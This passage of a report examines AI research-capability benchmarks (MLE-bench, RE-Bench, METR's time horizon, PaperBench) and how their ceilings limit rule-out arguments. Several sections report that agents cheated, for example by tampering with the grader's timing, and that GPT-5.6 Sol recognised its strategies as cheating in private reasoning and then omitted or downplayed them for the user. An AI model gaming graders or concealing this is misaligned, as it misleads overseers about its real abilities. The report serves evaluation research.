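Disarray's entry is marked for known leakage, meaning its makers acknowledged using test answers that had leaked into the competition files. Among entries without declared leakage, MLEvolve and an agent called PiEvolve share the best overall score, 61.3%.

The High group had much more headroom than the benchmark as a whole. The four best agents without declared leakage scored between 40.0% and 42.2% on it, or about six of the 15 competitions. Each competition is worth 6.7 percentage points, so small differences between agents mean little.

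Scores have continued to rise outside the leaderboard. MLEvolve reached 65.3% with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) reached 70.2% with a DeepSeek model. The highest score without known use of leaked answers appears to be 76.0%, or 57 medals in 75 competitions, in *Pro² Agent* (2026). Pro² Agent had 48 hours per competition, twice the usual limit, and some of the other agents had more powerful hardware than an A10. *Praxist* (2026), a paper on another of these agents, keeps its results separate from the public leaderboard because leaderboard entries follow different rules and average several runs.

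### Better models or better scaffolds

Chan and colleagues showed at launch how much the scaffold mattered. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE. With the general-purpose scaffolds OpenHands and MLAB, it won them in 4.4% and 0.8%. OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving their solutions for the full 24 hours. MLAB also often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window. AIDE kept prompting the model for a better solution until time ran out or it had made 500 attempts.

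Leaderboard entries that use the same model for the same number of hours allow similar comparisons:

| Model | Change of scaffold | All | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE to R&D-Agent | 17.1% to 22.4% | 11.7% to 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master to InternAgent | 29.3% to 36.4% | 24.4% to 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | 43.6% to 59.6% | 33.3% to 40.0% |

The Famou-Agent entries are less than three months apart. A developer with an indicative threshold of 50% would have found Gemini 2.5 Pro safely below it in October 2025 and well above it by the end of December, although the model was the same. GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Pro also rose when Scale gave it a more generous set-up.

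Better models helped too. R&D-Agent scored 22.4% with o1-preview, 30.2% with a combination of o3 and GPT-4.1, and 35.1% with GPT-5, which had half as much time. Once a scaffold is very good, a newer model may add less. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) lists Famou-Agent 2.0 on MLE-bench Lite at 75.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.3% with Gemini 3 Pro, a difference of one competition out of 22.

On the High group, the scaffold seems to have mattered more than the model. *MARS* (2026) reports that AIDE scored 15.6% there with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. AIDE had scored 11.7% with o1-preview, so replacing a 2024 model with one from late 2025 added only about 6 points. MLEvolve, also with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 42.2%, more than 24 points above AIDE. The comparison is rough, because the MARS team ran AIDE in its own environment and had an interest in beating it. Still, a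 developer that tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview only with AIDE would have greatly underestimated the model's capabilities.

Part of the improvement comes from how a scaffold searches for solutions. AIDE-style agents write a program, test it on data held back from training, and then choose which program to repair or improve next. In 2025, the AIRA project raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7% by redesigning this search. According to *ScienceFlow*'s summary of the research, more sophisticated ways of choosing the next program hardly helped as long as agents used AIDE's operators, the steps for writing and revising programs. The program that did best on the held-back data was also not always the best on the real test, which could mislead the search. Chan and colleagues had similarly seen GPT-4o lose medals during a run because AIDE sometimes replaced a better solution with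 a worse one.

Agents can also improve by reusing what they learned earlier. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* won medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions when it started with no stored skills, and 77.3% after building up skills over several rounds of work. A developer that tested it only without stored skills would have missed nearly half of the medals.

More attempts also raised scores substantially. With eight tries at each competition, o1-preview won a medal in 34.1% of them, twice its single-attempt rate, and GPT-4o matched o1-preview's single-attempt score with six tries. These multi-attempt scores count a competition as a success if any attempt earns a medal, so achieving them in practice would require knowing which attempt is best. More time helped GPT-4o less, raising its score from 8.7% with 24 hours to 11.8% with 100. A second GPU made no clear difference, and Chan and colleagues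 found no sign in the logs they read that GPT-4o had tried to use it.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found large differences between scaffolds with the same model, and argues that such gains depend on the scaffold's design rather than the model's reasoning. The gains still matter for safety, because if a model and scaffold can automate research together, the danger is the same whichever contributed more.

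### Leaked labels and crowded leaderboards

OpenAI lists known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions. As of April 2026, it had postponed the repairs to a second version so as not to invalidate existing scores. The faults are of three kinds:

- Four competitions leak their answers. In one, agents predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, but a field in the data names the person who gave the pizza. The other three leak through files in competitions on gesture recognition, smartphone positioning and kidney images.
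- Three have crowded leaderboards, where the top score is barely better than the median.
- Four have errors in their data or files. For instance, a chemistry competition leaves out the structures of the molecules in the test set, and one on medical images has columns missing from its sample submission.

Leaked answers, like contamination, lead to false alarms, but they account for only part of Disarray's 77.8%. The four competitions with reported leaks are worth 5.3 points, so Disarray would still have scored at least 72% without them. They could matter more for its 71.1% on the High group. Three of the four are outside MLE-bench Lite, and if all three belong to the High group, they are worth 20 points there, which would be most of Disarray's 29-point lead over MLEvolve. The rest of the lead could come from unreported leaks or from Disarray's combination of four models, including Claude Opus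 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

The leakage mark depends on an agent's makers noticing and reporting the problem, and the agent may not tell them about it. In a test called ImpossibleMLEBench, the UK's AI Security Institute asks models for impossibly good scores on machine-learning tasks to see whether they cheat. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, the institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning often described its strategies as cheating, but the model then played them down or left them out of its summary for the user.

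Crowded leaderboards can distort a score in either direction. When hundreds of teams have almost the same result, a tiny difference decides who gets a medal, and different test data could reverse it. A capable model may miss a medal by chance and look safer than it is. In the most extreme cases, many teams share a perfect score, and *MLE-World* (2026) cites a competition on recognizing cacti in aerial photographs where 150 teams tied for first place and an agent needs a perfect score to win gold.

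Missing data is the most worrying fault for a rule-out test, because it can stop even an excellent agent from winning a medal. Some other data errors make a task easier. In a speech-recognition competition, for example, the same speakers appear in both the training and test data. But that test also has far more kinds of label than it should, which makes the task harder. No one has audited MLE-bench the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, so there is no good estimate of how many medals these errors make impossible to win.

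Medals also fail to register some progress, since an agent can improve from the 20th percentile of human teams to the 80th without winning one. *MLE-World* ran experiments on 17 competitions, nine of which never produced a medal, so it relied mainly on the percentage of human entries that each submission beat. The choice of measure can also change which agent ranks higher. Pro² Agent won medals in more competitions than MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.0% against 65.3%), but won gold in fewer (25.3% against 34.7%).

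### MLE-Bench Revised

OpenAI uses MLE-Bench Revised, a version without medals, in its own safety evaluations. It is one of five tests of AI self-improvement in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), and OpenAI had also used it for GPT-5.6 in July. Its 72 problems include the most informative competitions from the original, with new ones from 2025 and 2026 replacing those that were saturated or uninformative. One of the new problems is the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge from the Arc Institute, a biology research organization. Recent competitions should also reduce contamination, at least until developers train models on later data.

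Agents can now make up to three submissions and use each one's score on the test data to improve the next. This is closer to a real Kaggle competition. Kaggle bases its final ranking on private results to limit the advantage of tuning to the public scores, but agents have little opportunity for such tuning with only three submissions.

OpenAI now scores a model's solution by the percentage of a reference set of solutions that it beats, instead of using human rankings. To produce the reference set, OpenAI runs a scaffold that spends extra computing power on each problem to find solutions that do well on the hidden test data. The model being scored works without that scaffold. Small improvements can now raise the score, and the model is compared with the results of a strong set-up, but the score no longer shows how the model compares with skilled people.

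OpenAI describes the revised test as closer to saturation than the original but more informative. Both can be true if many of the original competitions didn't distinguish between models. Suppose every leading model wins a medal in 40 of the original 75 competitions and none wins one in another 25. Only the remaining 10 would distinguish between the models, even though the highest possible score, 67%, looks far from saturated. Replacing the other 65 with competitions where results vary would reveal more about each model, even if the average score rose.

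That makes the revised test better for comparing models, but not necessarily for ruling out a dangerous ability, because it leaves less room for scores to rise. OpenAI shows the scores in charts but doesn't state the numbers in the text. OpenAI could create more room by building a new reference set with a stronger model, since every solution would rank lower against it. But the same model would then score lower with no change in its ability, so the indicative threshold would have to move too.

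## Do open-ended scores and human working time, as in RE-Bench and METR's task suite, avoid a ceiling?

Open-ended scores and human working time only partly avoid a ceiling. METR's RE-Bench has no maximum score, because an agent's score keeps rising as long as its solution improves. METR's later measure, the time horizon, has no maximum either. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured as the time they take skilled people. But an open-ended score supports a claim of inability only while skilled people still do better, and nobody can reliably measure a time horizon longer than the longest tasks available. METR ran short of long tasks in early 2026 and had added much longer ones by November.

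### A score with no maximum

RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems, which METR calls environments. The agent starts with a working but mediocre solution and improves it as far as it can in the time allowed. In Optimize LLM Foundry, for example, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) and must make the script run faster without changing what it does.

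METR puts the results from all seven environments on one scale, where the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution written by a person scores 1. For the fine-tuning script, METR uses the logarithm of the running time, so every halving of the time adds the same amount to the score. If the original script took eight minutes and the reference solution took two, each halving would be worth 0.5. An agent that got the script down to four minutes would score 0.5, and one that got it down to one minute would score 1.5.

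Unlike MLE-bench's medals, this scale gives credit for partial progress. The grader also measures results rather than checking for particular code, so it is less likely to reject an unusual solution that works.

Some environments leave less room for higher scores than others. In the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one, so a perfect prediction sets the maximum score. A script's running time also has a lower limit, though nobody knows in advance what it is in practice.

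To provide a human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at RE-Bench's environments. Researchers can therefore compare people and agents over the same length of time, which MLE-bench does not allow.

### People gained more from extra time

When RE-Bench launched, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts if both had a total of two hours per environment. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agents with 32 hours.

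The evidence of the agents' inability came from how much agents and experts each gained from more time. The experts scored a quarter as much as the agents at two hours and twice as much at 32, an eightfold gain relative to the agents. The two-hour result alone would have led readers to conclude that agents were already better at this work than experts. Research projects usually last weeks or months, so an agent that gains little after the first few hours probably can't carry one out alone, however good its early work is.

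Comparing a model with skilled people given the same amount of time makes for a better rule-out argument than a fixed pass mark. The score c that a dangerous model would be expected to reach is then the score those people achieve, rather than a percentage someone picked. The comparison also shows at what length of work the model starts to fall behind.

But the argument depends on the human lead continuing to grow beyond 32 hours, which METR did not test. The 32-hour figure itself represents four separate eight-hour attempts rather than one long project, and most of those attempts came from different people, since 61 people made the 71 attempts.

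Agents could also overtake the experts at 32 hours. Their scores could then keep rising, but there would be no better human result to compare them with. A developer whose model scored 2.5 would know that it had far outperformed the reference solution, but not whether it could automate research.

### How Google DeepMind used RE-Bench

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explicitly uses RE-Bench as a rule-out test. It reasons that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that performs poorly even on that part is unlikely to speed up AI progress much.

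The lab ran five of the seven environments, leaving out two that need internet access. Gemini 3 Pro had 16 two-hour attempts at each, or 32 hours, the budget at which people had beaten agents most clearly when the benchmark launched. To estimate the score and its margin of error, the lab made 24 runs, repeatedly drew 16 of them at random, and kept the best score from each draw. Keeping the best is reasonable because an agent that can see its scores can choose which solution to submit. The Scaling Law Experiment hides scores from the agent, so the lab took the average there.

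Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, and about the same on the other three tasks. Its combined score was "still substantially below the alert threshold", which Google DeepMind uses as an indicator, and the lab concluded that the model had reached neither of the lab's capability levels for machine-learning research. Google DeepMind didn't give the threshold's value alongside the result, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model scored.

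The test may have underestimated Gemini 3 Pro. The lab used METR's scaffold from the original study with minimal changes, and a better scaffold had greatly raised a model's score on MLE-bench. Dividing 32 hours into two-hour attempts also suits agents that gain little from longer runs, and would miss any gains a model could make by working for eight hours.

The conclusion about acceleration is weaker than the one about automation. Google DeepMind argued that because Gemini 3 Pro was below the warning threshold for automating research, it could not yet substantially accelerate research either. But a model that can't replace a team might still make the team much faster, and low scores for a model working alone are only indirect evidence of how much it would speed up a team.

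RE-Bench did stay useful for longer than some pass-or-fail tests. In the same round of testing, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges on Google DeepMind's older cybersecurity test, nearly twice as many as Gemini 2.5, and crossed the alert threshold. To show that the model was still below the capability level, the lab had to rely on 13 new, more realistic challenges, none of which Gemini 3 Pro completed from start to finish. RE-Bench was a year old by then and did not need replacing. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported further gains in machine-learning research for Gemini 3.1 Pro but judged the model too inconsistent to qualify. The lab updated its framework that April but did not change the wording of the two research levels.

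### Cheating on an open-ended score

Cheating can gain an agent far more on RE-Bench than on a pass-or-fail test, where the most it can gain is a pass. On RE-Bench, a script that only appears to finish instantly would get an enormous score. METR has caught agents cheating on these tasks, for instance by interfering with how the grader measures time instead of writing faster code. Taking the best of 16 attempts makes the problem worse, because a single undetected cheat would set the score for the whole environment.

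METR now uses language models, keyword searches and people to find suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers can wrongly penalize a run or wrongly let its score stand. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes cases from January 2026 in which agents lost marks for aiming at the score the instructions had asked for.

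### Turning human time into a measure of ability

RE-Bench is also one of three sets of tasks used to measure the time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined several tests because no single one was easy enough for the first language models and hard enough for recent ones. The tasks range from 66 single steps of software work, which take a person between one and 30 seconds, to RE-Bench at the hard end, where most experts make progress if they have eight hours. Most of the other tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks.

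METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Where it has no reliable times for a task, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. The agent then makes six independent attempts at every task.

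Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, whatever the value of k.

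METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the curve through those two points has a k of 1. The model should then pass about 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of tasks that take a person 64 hours.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

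METR fits the time-horizon curve to runs marked as successes or failures, so RE-Bench's scores are no longer open-ended once they are used to calculate a time horizon. An agent that passes a task by a wide margin gets no more credit than one that barely passes. The time horizon can still rise without limit in principle, but only if METR keeps adding longer tasks.

### Only five tasks of 16 hours or more

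METR needs tasks that are too long for a model to put an upper bound on that model's horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed others that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. But in its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the expanded suite "now nearly saturated".

Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year had been 24 hours, but by early March that seemed much too low to her.

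Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR could tell that the model was better than its predecessors, but not by how much. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore have been partly due to chance.

METR next estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take people that long. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The upper end of the interval was lower than for Opus 4.6, although the central estimate was higher, so neither upper end is very informative about the models.

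Five tasks are too few to reliably distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 48-hour one. Suppose all five take exactly 16 hours and the model gets one attempt at each. A model with a 16-hour horizon has a 50% chance of passing each task and will pass at least four about 19% of the time. With the same steepness as before, a model with a 48-hour horizon has a 75% chance of passing each task and will pass at least four about 63% of the time. Four passes out of five would favor the longer horizon without excluding the shorter one. Six attempts per task help less than one might expect, because a model often passes every attempt at a task or fails every one.

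To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer needs the upper end of the interval to fall below the threshold. Suppose the developer had decided that a model with a horizon below 40 hours, a normal working week, could not automate research. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 was less than a third of that, but the interval extended well past 40 hours. The test could no longer rule out the ability, even though the model had probably not reached the threshold.

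Cheating added to the uncertainty. METR's June 2026 time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as successes rather than failures lengthens the horizon, and with so few long tasks, scoring a few runs differently can change the estimate greatly. METR did not consider the figures robust.

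### Requiring a higher success rate

Raising the required success rate above 50% can let the same tasks measure stronger models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objected to claims that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart, arguing that the suite still had plenty of headroom at 80% success and even more at 95%. He regards reliability as the main weakness of these models, and a 50% horizon doesn't measure it.

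He is right about the headroom, but it may not last. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon would have to double twice to reach 16 hours. Horizons have been doubling about every four months, so that would take roughly eight months. The formula above gives a 95% horizon of only about 50 minutes, which leaves more room.

At such high success rates, however, faulty tasks become a problem again. If 6% of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 94% of the time and would have no 95% horizon. METR cites sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would also require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which accurate human times are harder to get.

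Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% is also less cautious, because a model could fall short of 80% and still do a lot of useful research. A 50% success rate may be enough for someone who can check the model's work, since the model can try again after a failure. Retrying won't help with tasks the model always fails, but GPT-5's results suggest that many tasks near the time horizon aren't like that.

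### Errors in the human times

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human times behind it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR took those times from a very small and biased sample of people. He also objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer has to be able to grade them, they don't involve working with others, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in the human times matters. METR treats each time as exact, even when it is a guess or comes from only a few attempts. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and accounting for them lengthened the horizons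 by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

This makes the time horizon better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what any one model can't do. A developer with a 40-hour threshold needs the actual number of hours, which is less reliable than the trend. If the human times are too short, as the omitted failures suggest, a model will look safer than it is.

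Equal proportional increases in human working time also don't always mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer with a 30-minute threshold would have had much less warning than a 3-minute horizon suggested. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, the relation was close to the one METR assumes, so this matters less for today's models.

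Other errors make models look too capable. METR's human testers don't know the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone familiar with it would often finish much sooner. Naam argues that the gap between these tasks and real research is very large. He calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, using data the companies published about their own use of AI, compared with hours on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold these figures down. But if Naam is broadly right, a long horizon on METR's tasks is weak evidence that a model can automate research, though a short one would still be reassuring.

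### Comparing costs instead of hours

METR has since returned to open-ended scores with a measure called the expenditure horizon. It compares how much improvement people and AI agents achieve for the same amount of money, counting human labor, the cost of running the AI and the computing power for experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the horizon as the budget at which the two are equally good value, with agents cheaper below it and people cheaper above it. Like the original RE-Bench comparison, the measure depends on people gaining more than agents do from additional resources.

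The first trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain.

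Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random variation. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. Estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

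People keep setting records in a contest like this, so the human reference keeps improving. Models should find it harder to far surpass than the expert scores on RE-Bench, which date from 2024. But later models can learn from published records, so a fair test has to start from a record newer than the model's training data. The measure can also reach a ceiling, as the time horizon did. If an agent were still the better value at $10,000, METR would know only that the expenditure horizon was higher than that, and would need a larger budget to find it. The evidence so far also comes from a single contest, in which every idea can be measured quickly and exactly, and this isn't true of most research.

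### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

On November 20, 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

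The longer tasks restored some of the headroom METR had lost. At that rate, though, models would go from tasks that take people a working week to tasks that take a working month, about 160 hours, in a little over seven months. Timing people on month-long tasks is slow and expensive, so METR will probably have to rely more on estimates, which are already a weakness of the long tasks.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on these than on coding. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

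Designing an evaluation is AI research, so the models' failure at it is more relevant to automated research than a low score on bug fixes would be. It is also harder to interpret, because the result depends on the opinions of METR's staff, and another group might have found some of the designs useful. A count of zero also gives no trend to extrapolate, so it doesn't show whether models are close to producing a useful design or years away.

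## How well did reproducing research papers, as in PaperBench, hold up?

Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the code an agent writes, is close to saturated. The best reported score rose from 43.4% in April 2025 to 93.0% in August 2026. The full test also requires the code to run and produce the paper's results. The best agent in OpenAI's main launch experiment scored 21.0% on the full test, and the developers that reported the recent high scores on Code-Dev did not publish scores on it. Models' progress on this harder part of the work is therefore much less clear.

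### Rebuilding a paper's experiments

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning singled out for prominent presentation. Replicating each one takes an expert at least several days. The researchers intended the test for use in safety policies like those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code from scratch. It can browse the web but may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The researchers searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and scored 10 of the 646 runs as zero.

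When the agent finishes, the testers copy its files to a fresh computer and run a script that should repeat all the experiments. This lets them distinguish real results from numbers the agent just typed into a file.

### How the marks add up

Each paper has a marking scheme, which the researchers wrote with one of the paper's authors over several weeks. It is a tree that divides the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in items that the grader can only pass or fail. There are 8,316 of these items across the 20 papers, and the agent never sees them. They are of three types:

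- Code Development: the code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution: the script actually ran a particular experiment.
- Result Match: the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

One PaperBench paper is about predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update. A Code Development item requires code that generates the model's answers on a certain dataset. An Execution item requires the script to have tested a simplified version of the prediction method on every dataset and model. The result to match is that the simplified version predicts less accurately.

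Every item and branch has a weight that reflects its importance, not its difficulty. The score for a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. In this invented example, a paper makes a main claim with a weight of 2 and a secondary claim with a weight of 1:

| Claim | Item | Weight within the claim | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Code for the new method | 1 | Yes |
| Main | Experiment ran | 1 | Yes |
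| Main | New method beats the old one | 2 | No |
| Secondary | Code for the comparison | 1 | Yes |
| Secondary | Experiment ran | 1 | No |
| Secondary | Comparison agrees with the paper | 2 | No |

The main claim scores 2 out of 4, or 50%, and the secondary claim 1 out of 4, or 25%. Since the main claim counts double, the paper's replication score is (2 × 50% + 25%) / 3, or about 42%, even though the agent reproduced neither finding.

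The headline figure is the plain average over all 20 papers, so each paper is worth 5 percentage points however large its tree is.

### Checking the AI judge

A person needs tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so OpenAI uses an AI model as the judge. For each item, the judge receives the paper, the marking scheme and the ten most relevant files from the submission.

To test the judge's reliability, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared their decisions with the judge's. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the decisions matched on 83% of items, compared with 48% for random guessing. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly passed and wrongly failed items, was also 0.83. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830 per submission instead of $66, so the researchers made o3-mini the standard judge.

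A judge like this is accurate enough to tell a model that scores 5% from one that scores 20%, but it is less useful near the top of the scale. If it wrongly failed 17% of correct items, a perfect submission would score only about 83%, and nobody could tell it from one with real mistakes. In a rule-out test, understating a model's ability is the dangerous kind of error, as it was with the broken graders in SWE-bench Verified.

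Starace and colleagues also hoped that others would test AI judges on submissions written to deceive them. Such tests matter more now that agents often cheat when they can, as METR found on its own tasks.

### Agents that stopped early

In the main experiment, each model had up to 12 hours per paper and used a simple scaffold called BasicAgent, which let it stop at any time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, followed by o1 at 13.2%. The other four models scored 6.0% or less. All the models except Claude often stopped early, and the stated reason was either that they had finished or that they had run into a problem they could not solve.

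The researchers then wrote a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which prevents the model from stopping early and prompts it to work in small steps. They tried it with three of the models:

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The change nearly doubled o1's score and more than tripled o3-mini's, but lowered Claude's, probably because the researchers had written prompts that suited OpenAI's models. With 36 hours instead of 12, o1 reached 26.0%. The widely quoted 21.0% is the best result with one scaffold, not the highest score in the original paper. Starace and colleagues said they did not believe their results were the limit of what these models could do.

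### People overtook o1 after a day

For a human baseline, OpenAI recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. Three people separately attempted each of four PaperBench papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

On the three papers where the best attempt lasted 48 hours, people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. The comparison favors people somewhat, because the human figure comes from the best of three attempts while o1's is an average.

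How the scores changed over time is more informative. o1 was ahead in the first hours, when the people were probably still working through the paper. But it improved little after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. RE-Bench had shown the same pattern. The agents in PaperBench also seem to have run very few serious experiments, since their final scripts took an average of only five and a half minutes of the 12 hours allowed.

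The human score also shows that a developer who set an indicative threshold at 80% would react far too late. Skilled people with 48 hours and an AI assistant scored below 50%, and a model that scored 45% on the same papers would have done better than they did.

### Grading only the code

One run of the full test with o1 cost about $8,000 for the agents and $1,300 for the judge. OpenAI therefore released Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only the Code Development items. It needs no GPU, the agents should cost about half as much, and grading costs $10 per paper instead of $66.

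Code-Dev is also much easier. The invented submission from earlier scores 42% on the full test but would score 100% on Code-Dev, because it passes both code items. At launch, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test with the same scaffold. Later Code-Dev scores should be compared with the 43.4%, not with the 21.0% from the full test.

The two versions are only weakly related. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between o1's scores on them, which means that differences in the Code-Dev score account for only about 23% of the variation in the full score (0.48 squared). They also fitted a straight line:

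full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 percentage points

For o1's Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the line gives 24.5%, almost exactly o1's actual result. For a Code-Dev score of 93%, it gives about 47%. That is a very rough guess, because the line describes a single model from 2024, and newer models may be much better at both writing and running experiments. But it shows how far apart the two scores could be.

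Code-Dev can still work as a rule-out test while scores are low, because a model that can't write the code for an experiment can't reproduce the experiment either. High scores are little evidence of whether a model can do the rest of the reproduction.

### From 43.4% to 93.0%

AI developers reported the later scores themselves. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports a score of 63.5% for the model it describes and also includes results for three competitors. Qwen, Alibaba's model development team, reported the highest scores after testing five models, including its own Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba (2026) launched that model on August 3, 2026, 16 months after PaperBench came out.

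| Model | Code-Dev score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43.4% | Starace and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.1% | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | *Kimi K2.5* |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.7% | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | Qwen |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | Qwen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | Qwen |

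These are easy to mistake for scores on the full test. Qwen's results table lists the benchmark as "PaperBench", and the use of Code-Dev is mentioned only in a note below it. Comparing the 93.0% with the original 21.0% would suggest a rise of 72 points, but the rise on Code-Dev was about 50.

Even that figure is approximate, because Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge instead of o3-mini and did not report how often Claude's grades agree with those of human graders. A more capable judge could raise scores by recognizing correct code that o3-mini missed, or lower them by finding more mistakes. It might also give higher scores to models from its own family, although two of the models it ranked highest came from other companies.

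The change of scaffold probably had the opposite effect. Qwen used BasicAgent, which had let o1 stop early on the full test, while o1's 43.4% came from the scaffold that forced it to continue. The newer models did well without being forced to continue, so stopping early no longer seems to be much of a problem.

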